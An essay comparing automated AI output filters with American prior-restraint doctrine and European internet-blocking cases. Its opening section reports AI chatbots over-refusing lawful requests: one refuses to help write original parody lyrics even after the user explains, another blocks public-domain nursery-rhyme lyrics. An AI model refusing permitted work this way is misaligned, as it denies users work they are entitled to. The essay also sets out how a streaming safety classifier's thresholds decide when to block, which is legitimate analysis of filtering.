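# Prior Restraint Law and the EU Upload-Filter Cases as Guides for Filtering AI Outputs

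## What is an AI output filter, and why compare it with censorship?

An AI output filter is an automated check that can block, cut off or replace text, images, sound or computer code produced by an AI system before the user receives it. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use these filters to block material they consider dangerous or unlawful, increasingly under pressure from statutes, court orders and the threat of lawsuits. Courts in the United States and Europe have long distrusted measures that stop expression before it reaches anyone. Most of their cases concerned newspapers, films and, more recently, files uploaded to internet platforms.

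A user might ask a chatbot for a parody of a well-known song, with new words about a bad landlord, and the chatbot might reply that it cannot reproduce copyrighted lyrics. The user has not asked for a reproduction, and parody is often lawful. American courts can treat it as fair use, and EU copyright law has an exception for it. Something similar happened to Complete Music Update (2024), a music-business news service, which asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for help with new lyrics about the deaths of Buddy Holly and the Big Bopper, the event behind the song "American Pie". Claude answered that it could not reproduce copyrighted lyrics, and kept refusing after the writer explained that the lines should be original. In another chat the same day, it had agreed to help and asked what other details to include. Chatbots have changed a good deal since then, but users still have little way of knowing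 what caused a refusal.

### Where a refusal comes from

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a model by itself as an inert artifact, which a company makes usable by building it into a larger software system. Developers can adjust both the model and the surrounding system before and after release, and a chatbot's refusal can come from either.

The model itself may have produced the refusal. Developers rate sample answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer, until a refusal becomes the most likely reply to certain requests. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it is aiming for in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) instructs its models to respect creators' rights. For example, if a user asks for the lyrics of a song still in copyright, the model should decline to give the full text but can offer an analysis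 of the themes. A request for a parody is different but looks similar, and a model trained on many examples of refusing lyrics may refuse the parody as well. Strictly speaking, this is not an output filter, because no separate check has intercepted a draft, but the result is the same for the user.

The refusal may instead come from a classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model that only assigns scores. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the Azure OpenAI service runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through a set of classifiers. A classifier on the prompt acts before the model writes anything. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that attaches a policy category and a confidence score to each request, so that an operator can block clear cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a human reviewer.

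A classifier on the reply works on the draft itself, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the arithmetic for a filter of this type. At each token (a word or a piece of a word) the classifier computes a probability p that the reply so far is unsafe. The filter fires at the first token where either of these conditions holds:

- p is at least 0.975;
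- p is at least 0.70 at that token and at the one before it.

Two scores of 0.75 in a row therefore trigger the rule, but a lone 0.8 between two low scores does not. Once the rule is triggered, the verdict stands whatever the model would have written next. The company running the chatbot can then cut the reply off, replace it with harmless text, or let it finish and send it for review. Lenin and colleagues built their classifier to catch material on subjects such as weapons, malware and self-harm. A classifier for copyright could apply the same rule after training on different examples.

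Users can sometimes see such a filter working. In a November 2026 post titled *Gemini refused to give me the lyrics to Twinkle Twinkle Little Star*, an anonymous user reported that Google's chatbot had twice started the nursery rhyme, stopped, removed the text and shown a refusal. The lyrics are more than two hundred years old and in the public domain. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but we would expect text to appear and then vanish if a filter were checking the reply as the model produced it. A model trained to refuse would more likely have declined at the start.

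A matching tool is cruder. It checks the draft for overlap with an index of known works. Microsoft's *Protected material* describes one such service, which counts more than 11 words of a song's lyrics or more than 200 characters of a news article as a match. The list of acceptable material includes short excerpts, links and songs in the public domain, but does not mention parody. A parodist who keeps a twelve-word line of the chorus so that listeners recognise the original would exceed the limit.

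Length alone does not determine whether such a line is lawful. Henderson, Li and colleagues explain in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) that American fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. A word count is relevant to the amount taken and little else. They called for output filters that work at the level of meaning, which would bring filtering closer to the legal test.

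### Two kinds of error

A filter makes a false positive if it blocks the lawful parody and a false negative if it lets through a word-for-word copy of the song. When a filter aimed at unlawful material blocks lawful material, lawyers and engineers call this over-blocking. The false positive rate measures it as the share of lawful items that the filter blocks.

A classifier's threshold determines how many errors of each kind it makes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot drafts 1,000 replies about songs, of which 50 copy unlawfully and 950 are lawful. With the threshold at 0.9, the filter might catch 30 of the unlawful replies and wrongly block 10 of the lawful ones, a false positive rate of about 1%. At 0.5, it might catch 45 but wrongly block 95, a rate of 10%. About two thirds of the blocked replies would then be lawful, because lawful replies are far more common. Lowering the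 threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, while a better classifier can reduce both. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each error is and for whom. A company that may owe damages for every false negative and pays nothing for a false positive has a clear reason to set it low.

Classifiers make fairly predictable errors. Harmful and harmless texts on a subject share most of their vocabulary, so a nurse's harmless question about overdose levels can trigger a filter. Lenin and colleagues found that their classifier at first based its decisions on the question and ignored the answer. When they tested it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, and they had to retrain it.

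Checking a reply while it is being generated adds a problem of timing. The opening words of an answer about a chemical compound may lead to a refusal, a textbook summary or a recipe. A filter that stops replies early will cut off some legitimate explanations, and one that waits until the content is clear may act after the user has read the recipe.

Developers usually calculate such figures by counting errors against their own content policy, which can be stricter than the law. A filter that perfectly enforces a ban on a lawful subject therefore has no false positives by the developer's count, even though it blocks lawful speech every time it fires.

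### Stopping speech and punishing it afterwards

The comparison with censorship rests on an old distinction between licensing before publication and punishment afterwards. Under England's Licensing Act of 1662, nobody could lawfully print a book without entering it with the Stationers' Company, a government monopoly, and obtaining a licence from an official. The Act lapsed in 1695. Emerson recounts in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) that members of the House of Commons objected to the absurdities and petty grievances of the system in operation, and had not come to believe in free printing as a principle. The law against seditious libel, which punished people after publication, remained in force, and prosecutions became more frequent.

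In the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), the English jurist William Blackstone defined liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications". Anyone could publish what they liked, but had to take the consequences if it was unlawful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel* reprints the passage, in which Blackstone argues that licensing makes one man the "arbitrary and infallible judge" of every disputed point in learning, religion and government, whereas punishment follows a fair trial.

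This freedom was narrow. Blackstone accepted punishment for blasphemous and seditious writing, and truth was no defence in a criminal prosecution for libel. His account of the common law is also open to dispute. *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech* (Bird, 2020) re-examines the conventional view that he summarised it faithfully. American courts nonetheless built on his distinction.

Emerson argued that stopping a text beforehand is worse than punishing its author later, even if the text is equally unlawful in both cases, because of how the two systems work in practice. When punishment follows publication, readers have seen the work and can judge both it and the prosecution. If a censor bans a text, readers never see it and seldom learn the censor's reasons. A prosecutor must also prove a case in court, usually to a jury, against a presumption of innocence, while a licensing official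 decides alone and a court may never review the decision. Prosecution takes time, money and staff, which makes officials think before they start, whereas a licenser can suppress a text with "a simple stroke of the pen". Emerson added that licensing subjects everything to inspection, including innocent work, and that officials employed to look for things to suppress will tend to find them.

Much of this also applies to the refused parody. The filter checks every reply, whether or not anyone has complained. The user sees a refusal but never the draft, and no court has ruled that the draft infringed anything. The company spends almost nothing to block one more reply.

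The distinction has had critics. Emerson quotes a legal writer who concluded in 1949 that the doctrine had outlived its usefulness, and he concedes that severe, ruthlessly enforced punishment can silence people as effectively as a licenser. Some publishers preferred advance clearance because it clarified their legal position. Emerson thought this served the public poorly, since it ignores the bolder writers who would have taken the risk.

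### Voluntary and mandated filters

Blackstone's licenser was an officer of the state, but most AI output filters belong to private companies, which may have installed them for their own reasons. A filter is voluntary if a company runs it by choice, without legal compulsion or threat, and mandated if a statute, a court order or a liability rule requires it, whether explicitly or in practice.

The words "in practice" will be hard to apply. In July 2026 ChatGPT began refusing to write in the style of famous authors, living or dead (Hajdari, 2026, *Copyright win*; Moon, 2026, *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*). American copyright protects particular expression but not style, so the law did not require this. But OpenAI was defending many lawsuits from authors and publishers, and The Next Web (2026) interpreted the change as more a legal decision than a matter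 of craft. If that reading is right, the refusal was neither clearly voluntary nor clearly mandated. Emerson mentions older examples in the American film and comic-book industries, which set up private censorship partly to be more certain about what they could safely release.

American courts apply the First Amendment to the US Constitution only where they find state action, meaning that the government is responsible for the restriction. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is addressed to the Union's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. A company that stops its AI from writing parodies out of taste or caution will therefore seldom violate anyone's constitutional rights, but if a statute compels the same refusal, users and companies can challenge the statute in court.

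### The two bodies of law

In American law, a prior restraint is a state measure that stops expression before it is communicated, rather than punishing it afterwards. The modern doctrine starts with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The majority opinion, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*, treats preventing previous restraints as the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee. Minnesota had no licensing office, but Emerson points out that the law's effect was what mattered, because an editor who wanted to stay out of jail would have had to clear doubtful articles with the judge in advance. Since the doctrine considers effects, it could arguably apply to a filter. The rule is not absolute, and later decisions such as *Freedman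 v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, allow some advance review under strict procedural conditions.

The European cases are more recent and deal directly with automated filters. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could not order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for infringing files, partly because such a system might fail to tell lawful material from unlawful. EU law also forbids member states from imposing general monitoring, which means checking everything users post for unlawful material. In 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive whose Article 17 makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they try to prevent them, which in practice means using upload filters. Poland argued that this violated the freedom to express and receive information under Article 11 of the Charter. In *Poland v Parliament* (2022), the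 Court upheld the provision, but only because of its safeguards for lawful uploads.

Neither line of cases involved text written by a machine. An upload filter blocks something a person has made and wants to share, whereas a chatbot that withholds a parody is withholding text no person has written, and the user can still rephrase the request or write the parody alone. The first question is therefore whether the comparison holds at all, and for which filters. The second is practical. If a state requires AI companies to filter outputs, what safeguards would these cases demand for the lawful replies that the filter will inevitably block?

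## What counts as a prior restraint in American law, and when is one allowed?

American judges presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional, and the government needs an unusually strong case to overcome that presumption. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes its definition from *Alexander v. United States* (1993), where the Supreme Court described prior restraints as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" before the communication takes place. The classic example is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Anyone who disobeys it can be punished for contempt of court. The Court has also applied the label more widely, including to a committee that only wrote letters.

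### A newspaper and a list of exceptions

The law challenged in *Near v. Minnesota* classed scandalous newspapers as a public nuisance and let judges shut them down. In the autumn of 1927, the *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis published nine issues, most of them accusing officials of letting a gangster run the city's gambling and bootlegging. The articles were also viciously antisemitic. Floyd Olson, the county attorney and one of the officials attacked, brought the case. A judge closed the paper and permanently forbade its publishers to produce another of the same kind. If they disobeyed, they faced a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in jail.

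Publishers could defend themselves under the law by proving that their articles were true and printed with good motives and for justifiable ends. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority, did not think this defence made the law constitutional. He reasoned that if legislators could require such proof in court, they could also require publishers to present it to an official for anything they intended to print, and legislators could decide for themselves which ends were justifiable. Officials who believed that the paper had defamed them could still sue for libel.

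In the majority opinion, Hughes accepted that some restraints might be lawful. He wrote that a wartime government could, for example, stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships, and that the authorities could act against obscene publications and incitement to violence. None of these examples applied to the *Saturday Press*, so they were not part of the ruling and did not strictly bind later courts, but lawyers defending restraints have relied on them ever since. Hughes also left open whether a court could stop a publication to protect someone's private rights, a question that later mattered for defamation and copyright.

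Justice Pierce Butler, one of four dissenters, objected that Minnesota had no official who approved writing before publication, as the old English censors had. A judge had acted on nine issues that the public had already read, and the defendant had offered no evidence at trial. Butler considered the judge's order a remedy for a wrong already committed, not a form of censorship like the English system. Law professors took up a version of this objection fifty years later.

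### Censorship by letter

In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how Rhode Island had kept publications off sale without formally banning them. The state had created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which could educate the public and recommend prosecutions. The Commission wrote to distributors, naming books and magazines, including the novel *Peyton Place*, that most of its members considered objectionable for readers under eighteen. Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler that supplied most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. They typically asked for its cooperation or thanked it in advance, mentioned the Commission's duty to recommend prosecution of people who sold obscenity, and said that the local police had the list. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the wholesaler had done. By then it had generally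 stopped taking orders for the listed titles and was returning unsold copies to the publishers.

Rhode Island argued that the Commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, called that view naive. "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats", he wrote, and the trial court had found that the notices intimidated distributors. The Court therefore treated the Commission's conduct as the state's. It also held that the scheme was a system of prior restraint, which carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity. Brennan considered it more dangerous than the criminal law because it suppressed publications without a trial. The Commission gave publishers no hearing, and no court reviewed its lists. It did not explain whether it thought a title was obscene or only bad for the young. The state's attorney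 general conceded that several of the listed publications were not obscene, yet adults as well as young people lost access to them.

The four publishers who sued had not received the notices. Brennan let them sue partly because distributors were unlikely to go to court. A distributor loses little money when it loses a few titles, so if only distributors could sue, much of the suppression would go unchallenged. The same problem can arise wherever officials pressure an intermediary instead of the speaker.

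Brennan still allowed police and prosecutors to talk privately to a distributor if they genuinely wanted to help him comply with a valid law. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the Commission needed little more than a warning about its tone, since any publisher with a competent lawyer could ignore the letters or ask a court to rule on them. The question of when advice becomes a threat came before the Court again in 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo* and *Murthy v. Missouri*.

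### The film censor and the three safeguards

Two years after *Bantam Books*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a real licensing system in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. Maryland prosecuted him, and its courts upheld the conviction, although the state admitted that the film was harmless and that the Board would have licensed it.

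Freedman challenged the Board's procedure. Four years earlier, in a case from Chicago, the Court had rejected the argument that advance review was always unconstitutional. The Board had no deadline for a decision. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to appeal to the courts and could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling came after four months and final victory after six.

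Brennan, again writing for the majority, cited Emerson on the danger that a censor will protect free expression less well than an independent judge would. Maryland's highest court had overturned the Board in every reported case, and Brennan cited three of them. But the Board's mistakes would usually stand, because few exhibitors would appeal. One film is seldom worth a long lawsuit, and a distributor can make his money in states without censors.

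The majority held that a state may require exhibitors to submit every film in advance, but only with these safeguards:

- **The censor must go to court and prove its case.** Within a short period fixed in advance, it must either license the film or ask a judge to stop it. It has to show that the Constitution does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to show that it does.
- **Any restraint before the ruling must be brief.** It can only preserve the existing position, for the shortest fixed period that allows a judge to decide properly.
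- **The final court decision must come quickly.** Even a mistaken and temporary refusal can discourage an exhibitor.

Maryland's procedure failed on every point, and the Court reversed the conviction. Brennan pointed to a model, the New York law on obscene books that the Court had upheld in *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957). That law entitled a seller to a hearing one day after both sides had set out their positions, and the judge had to rule within two days after the hearing ended. Brennan did not impose those exact limits on films. Exhibitors book them well ahead, so a state could let exhibitors submit films early enough to finish any litigation before opening night.

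Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed with the result but would have abolished film censorship altogether, however quickly the censors worked. The majority still let a state inspect every film before the public saw it, as long as a court made the final decision and the officials bore the burden of going to court.

### When fewer safeguards are enough

Later cases reduced these requirements for other kinds of licence. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), adult bookshops, cinemas and motels challenged a city licensing scheme. The police chief had thirty days to decide on an application, but could not approve it until inspectors had passed the premises, and the inspectors had no deadline. Six justices found the scheme invalid because it lacked safeguards, but disagreed on which ones it needed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three of them, required a time limit on the city's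 decision and prompt access to a court. She did not require the city to start the lawsuit or prove its case, reasoning that its officials were not judging the content of any book or film and that a business that could not open without a licence had every incentive to sue. The other three justices would have required all of the *Freedman* safeguards.

The Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), holding unanimously that the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to content-neutral permit systems, in which officials decide the time, place and manner of an event without regard to what anyone will say there. Chicago required a permit for park events of more than fifty people and had refused some applications from campaigners for legal marijuana. The Court still required the city to have standards clear enough for a court to review its decisions.

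Two years later, in *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts*, a Colorado city argued that if it refused an adult bookshop a licence, the shop was entitled only to prompt access to a court. The Court held that the judge's decision had to be prompt too. But it found Colorado's ordinary court procedures adequate without a special deadline, because the city was applying fairly objective criteria, such as the applicant's age and whether the applicant had recently lost another licence. Judges could also speed up urgent cases.

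These rulings relaxed the *Freedman* safeguards only for officials who were not judging content. Mark and Scher argue that a government licensing scheme for AI models might qualify as content-neutral if its safety tests targeted dangerous conduct. But they concede that preventing a model from giving out instructions for biological weapons will probably require filtering text by its content. A rule requiring that kind of filter seems unlikely to qualify for the exemption in *Thomas*.

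### How strong the government's case must be

The procedural cases left open how much harm justifies stopping speech that the Constitution protects. The leading case on that question is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), usually called the Pentagon Papers case. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop publication. The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers four days later, by six votes to three. In a joint opinion of three paragraphs, the Court said little more than that the government had a heavy burden to justify the restraint and had not met it.

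The justices in the majority gave their own reasons. Black and Douglas would have allowed no such restraint. Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea, and he thought even the temporary orders in the case had been unlawful. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Lawyers now often quote Stewart's phrase as the test, although only two justices signed his opinion. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, at least five justices and perhaps six accepted that some prior restraint could be constitutional, but no coherent doctrine has emerged from their opinions.

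White voted against the injunction even though he was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests. He also warned the newspapers that they might face prosecution for it. The government might therefore be able to punish a disclosure as a crime after publication even when it could not block it in advance.

Both White and Brennan distinguished the copyright cases. A court can stop a newspaper from printing someone else's copyrighted work, but White noted that the copyright holder is then a private party enforcing a private right. Brennan added that copyright protects only the form of words, not the ideas. He also distinguished *Freedman* because it concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. In the Pentagon Papers case, everyone agreed that the material was protected, so the government needed much more than a fair procedure.

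In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found a danger serious enough and stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Mark and Scher recount that the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge had been right. The case also shows a practical weakness of injunctions against publishing information, which is that they bind the people named in the order, but anyone else who knows the secret can publish it.

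The Court offered a more usable test in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Erwin Simants was charged with murdering six people in Sutherland, a town of about 850, and Judge Hugh Stuart feared that news coverage would make a fair trial impossible. Stuart issued an order that, after Nebraska's highest court narrowed it, barred the press from reporting confessions and other facts that strongly implicated Simants until the court had chosen a jury.

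Chief Justice Warren Burger started from Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a court weighs the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, against the restriction needed to avoid it. For a gag order on the press, he looked at the nature and extent of the coverage, whether other measures would reduce its effects, and how well the order would work. Those other measures include moving the trial, delaying it, questioning jurors carefully, and instructing them to ignore what they have read. Suppose publicity creates a 40% risk of a biased jury, and these measures would cut that to 10%. Adding a gag order would cut it only to 8%, because people in a small town would still gossip. The judge must weigh the restraint against that two-point reduction rather than the original 40% risk.

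The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Stuart had good reason to expect intense publicity. But his view of its effect on jurors was speculative, and nobody had found that the alternatives would fail. All nine justices voted to set the order aside. Justices Brennan, Stewart and Thurgood Marshall would have ruled out such orders against the press entirely.

### Why an injunction can be harder to challenge than a law

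Freedman could ignore the film law without applying for a licence, wait to be prosecuted and then argue that the law was unconstitutional. Someone who disobeys an injunction is usually in a worse position. Under the collateral bar rule, American courts generally refuse to let people defend themselves against a contempt charge by arguing that the order was invalid. People must obey the order and ask a court to lift it.

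*Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) shows how harsh the rule can be. In April 1963 an Alabama judge, having heard only the city's side, forbade civil rights leaders to march without a permit. Martin Luther King Jr. and others marched at Easter anyway, and the state court sentenced them to five days in jail. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions 5–4 because the marchers had not first asked the judge to withdraw or narrow his order. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, the Court held that the city had applied its permit ordinance unconstitutionally, and reversed a conviction under it for one of the same marches.

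The majority in *Walker* left room for exceptions, such as when an order is transparently invalid or the courts have frustrated attempts to challenge it. Some states, including California, do not follow the rule. Where it applies, it can destroy the value of speech that depends on timing. For example, a campaigner who obeys an unlawful order the week before an election may not win the appeal until after the vote.

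### Severe punishment is not a prior restraint

A penalty can silence someone without counting as a prior restraint. In *Alexander*, the case behind the definition above, a jury found the owner of more than a dozen adult shops and cinemas guilty of obscenity and racketeering offences. The obscenity convictions rested on four magazines and three videotapes. The judge sent him to prison, and the government took his businesses and almost $9 million in proceeds. It then destroyed his stock, most of which no court had found obscene.

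Alexander argued that the seizure stopped him from selling lawful books and films in future. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, for the majority, replied that no order forbade him to sell anything, and that he could open a new shop the next day as long as he did not use assets connected with his crimes. The Court treated the seizure as punishment for past offences and sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether it was excessive. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought the distinction between punishment and prior restraint was unrealistic here, since the government had destroyed a large business in protected speech because of seven items.

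The majority's definition is clear, but it leaves out how much lawful speech a penalty suppresses. A company facing ruinous damages may suppress more lawful speech than one under a narrow injunction, but under the reasoning in *Alexander* the damages are not a prior restraint. The company would have to challenge them under other First Amendment rules.

### Speech that a court has already judged unlawful

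*Kingsley Books*, Brennan's model in *Freedman*, allowed an injunction against selling particular books after a judge had found them obscene. The Court applied similar reasoning to a newspaper in *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973). The paper had printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, and a city commission ordered it to stop doing so for most jobs. The Court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority objected to prior restraints mainly because they suppress speech before anyone has properly determined that it is unprotected. This order had not taken effect before the courts decided that the First Amendment did not protect the practice. It was also clear and no broader than necessary, and the paper had repeated the practice so often that nobody had to guess what it would publish.

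Many courts now accept that a judge may forbid someone to repeat a specific statement after a trial has established that it is unlawful, most often in defamation cases. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an order against a neighbour who kept telling people, falsely, that a restaurant served tainted food and had connections with prostitution, but limited it to statements proved defamatory at trial. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed in *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014). It would let a judge order a defendant to take down posts that a court had found defamatory, but not forbid him to make the same claims again. A false statement may later become true, or may appear in a new context where it is only an opinion. A defendant can also evade a narrow order by rewording the statement, while a broader order would cover statements that no judge has examined.

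The US Supreme Court has not settled the question, though it had the chance in *Tory v. Cochran* (2005). FIRE, a free-speech organisation, reports in *Near v. Minnesota ex rel. Olson, County Attorney* that the order in that case barred a man from ever speaking about the lawyer Johnnie Cochran in a public place again, whether favourably or not. Cochran died before the ruling, and the Court threw out the order as too broad without deciding whether a narrower one would have been lawful.

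Even the courts that accept this exception limit it to words a judge has considered. They do not extend it to new material that looks similar, because that would recreate the problem in *Near*, where the publishers could not know in advance whether they would be jailed for their next issue.

### Blocking websites in Pennsylvania

*Center for Democracy and Technology v. Pappert* (2004) applied several of these rules to internet blocking. A 2002 Pennsylvania law let the attorney general obtain a court order requiring internet providers to block their customers' access to child pornography, which the First Amendment does not protect. His office mostly bypassed the courts and sent providers informal notices instead. The providers usually complied by blocking a numerical internet address or a domain name. Blocking one address could cut off thousands of unrelated sites that shared it.

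Judge Jan DuBois, of the federal trial court in Philadelphia, found that the providers had blocked more than 1.1 million innocent sites while trying to block fewer than 400 containing child pornography. The state argued that the providers had chosen crude methods themselves. DuBois did not accept this argument, because the precise alternative, blocking individual page addresses, was not practical for most providers at the time.

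He held that the informal notices were a prior restraint for the reasons in *Bantam Books*. The formal orders did not satisfy *Freedman*. The website's owner had no right to be heard before a judge issued one, and the judge needed to find only probable cause, which is much less than proof at a trial. A block could also continue after the owner had removed the unlawful material, which made it resemble the permanent ban in *Near*.

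*Pappert* is a trial court's ruling and binds no other court, but it is probably the closest American precedent for a filter that the state requires and private companies operate. DuBois judged the law by what the available technology did in practice, and did not let the state's lawful aim excuse the damage to other people's sites.

### Does the timing matter that much?

Some scholars have long thought that judges give too much weight to whether a restriction comes before or after publication. The best-known version of this argument is *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), by John Calvin Jeffries Jr., a law professor at the University of Virginia. He pointed out that courts use "prior restraint" for both licensing systems and injunctions, which are very different. Under a licensing system, everyone must get an official's permission before publishing. An injunction applies to particular people,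 comes from a judge, and usually follows some kind of hearing. Jeffries thought the traditional suspicion of licensing was justified but saw much less reason to extend it to injunctions.

A criminal law may deter more speech than an injunction. It applies to everybody and is often vague, so cautious people avoid saying anything it might cover. An injunction applies to one person and specifies what that person may not say. Jeffries concluded that courts should stop treating prior restraint as a separate category and ask directly whether the speech is protected and whether the restriction is too broad. On this view, the order in *Near* was wrong because it was too broad, and a Minnesota statute making it a crime to publish a scandalous newspaper would have been just as bad.

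William Mayton had gone further in a 1982 article, arguing that injunctions can be better for free speech than later punishment because a speaker learns where the limit is before risking prison. Martin Redish took a middle position in 1984, arguing that a restraint should be judged by whether a court held a full and fair hearing before it took effect. His test would rule out temporary injunctions and most administrative censorship but permit a final injunction after a trial. It also fits *Freedman* and *Pittsburgh Press* better than a rule based on timing alone.

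Defenders of the traditional rule have several replies. Burger wrote in *Nebraska Press* that the threat of a later penalty "chills" speech, but a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for a time. A brave publisher can defy a criminal law and let the public judge the result. Stephen Barnett argued in 1977 that injunctions are special because the collateral bar rule removes that option. This is a strong argument where the collateral bar rule applies, though it could equally be a reason to abolish that rule.

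Vincent Blasi offered a broader defence in 1981. He argued that judges and licensers both have to decide before the words have reached an audience, so they must guess at harms that might never occur. Like Emerson, he also thought that officials would overuse a convenient power. Jeffries knew Blasi's argument but was not persuaded that it justified treating injunctions like licences. Prosecutors can bring weak cases too, and judges in criminal trials also speculate about harm.

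The cases support Blasi on some points. The government predicted serious damage from the Pentagon Papers but could not prove it to the Court, and Judge Stuart was guessing about jurors he had never met. But these examples involve temporary or hurried orders, which Redish would also reject, so they are only weak evidence against an injunction that follows a full trial. The critics' case is weaker still when applied to Maryland's film board or Pennsylvania's blocking notices, where officials suppressed lawful material without a proper hearing. Jeffries did not ask courts to place more trust in systems that require everyone to get permission before speaking.

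## How have European courts treated blocking and filtering before publication?

Two European courts have ruled on blocking and filtering. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 countries. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law, including the Charter. Neither has adopted the strong American presumption against prior restraint. The Strasbourg court accepts such restraints if a clear law keeps them narrow and judges can review them properly. The Court of Justice has mostly dealt with the more technical question of how much a state may require an internet company to search for.

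### What the European Convention allows

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. States may restrict it by law if the restriction serves a listed aim, such as preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The article does not mention prior restraint.

The leading case is *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991). In June 1986 the two newspapers reported allegations of misconduct in the security service MI5. The allegations came from Peter Wright, a former officer whose memoir, *Spycatcher*, the British government was trying to suppress in Australia. English judges ordered the papers to publish nothing more from Wright until a trial had decided whether the information was confidential. The book went on sale in the United States in July 1987, but the House of Lords, then the highest British court, kept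 the temporary orders in force. They lasted until October 1988, when the government lost the case.

The Strasbourg judges held that the Convention does not forbid prior restraints, but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny", especially for the press, because news soon loses its value. They accepted the orders for the first year by 14 votes to 10, reasoning that a trial about confidentiality would be pointless if the papers had already published everything. They unanimously found a violation for the period after the American publication, when the material was no longer secret. Five judges would have ruled out such orders except in war or a similar emergency. In the Pentagon Papers case, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court lifted the restraints after about two weeks.

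*Association Ekin v. France* (2001) concerned a 1939 French decree that let the interior minister ban any publication that was of foreign origin or in a foreign language. In 1988 he banned *Euskadi en guerre*, a book about the Basque conflict. The decree did not define "foreign origin" or list the grounds for a ban. The publisher could go to court only after the ban had taken effect, and French judges had traditionally looked only for obvious errors. The publisher took more than nine years to win. The Strasbourg court considered this review inadequate and found no pressing need for the ban.

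### Blocking the wrong website

In *Case of Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered a block that had cut off lawful websites along with its target. Yıldırım published his academic work through Google Sites, a website-hosting service. In June 2009 a Turkish criminal court ordered a block on another site there, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk. The telecommunications authority advised that it could block that site only by blocking the whole service, and the court extended the order to all of Google Sites the next day. Yıldırım asked the Turkish court to block only the targeted site's address. It refused, relying on the authority's advice, and he still could not reach his own site almost three years later.

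The Strasbourg judges classed the block as a prior restraint because Turkey had imposed it before any court had ruled on the merits of the case. Their definition is broader than Blackstone's, which covers only restraints imposed before publication. Both sites were already online, so readers might have seen the material long before the block.

The judges held that restraints of this kind need a legal framework that ensures "tight control over the scope of bans" and effective judicial review, and Turkey had neither. Its statute allowed blocks on publications suspected of certain offences, but nobody suspected Yıldırım's site or Google Sites as a whole. It also did not require Turkish judges to consider whether a narrower block would work, or to weigh the harm to other users. In a separate opinion, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque proposed minimum conditions for any blocking law, including a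 time limit, notice to the people affected and a right of appeal.

In June 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in four blocking cases. One involved Electronic Publishing News, a site run by Vladimir Kharitonov. Fortune (2020) reported that Russia had blocked the site in 2012 because it shared an internet address with a site that broke a law against promoting drug use. Pennsylvania's blocking notices had caused the same kind of damage. The court found that the block on Kharitonov's site had no legal basis, since the site contained nothing unlawful. Russian law did not require officials to check who else used an address or to notify the owners. No court or other independent body had approved the block, and the Russian judges who heard Kharitonov's complaint considered only whether the officials had acted within their powers.

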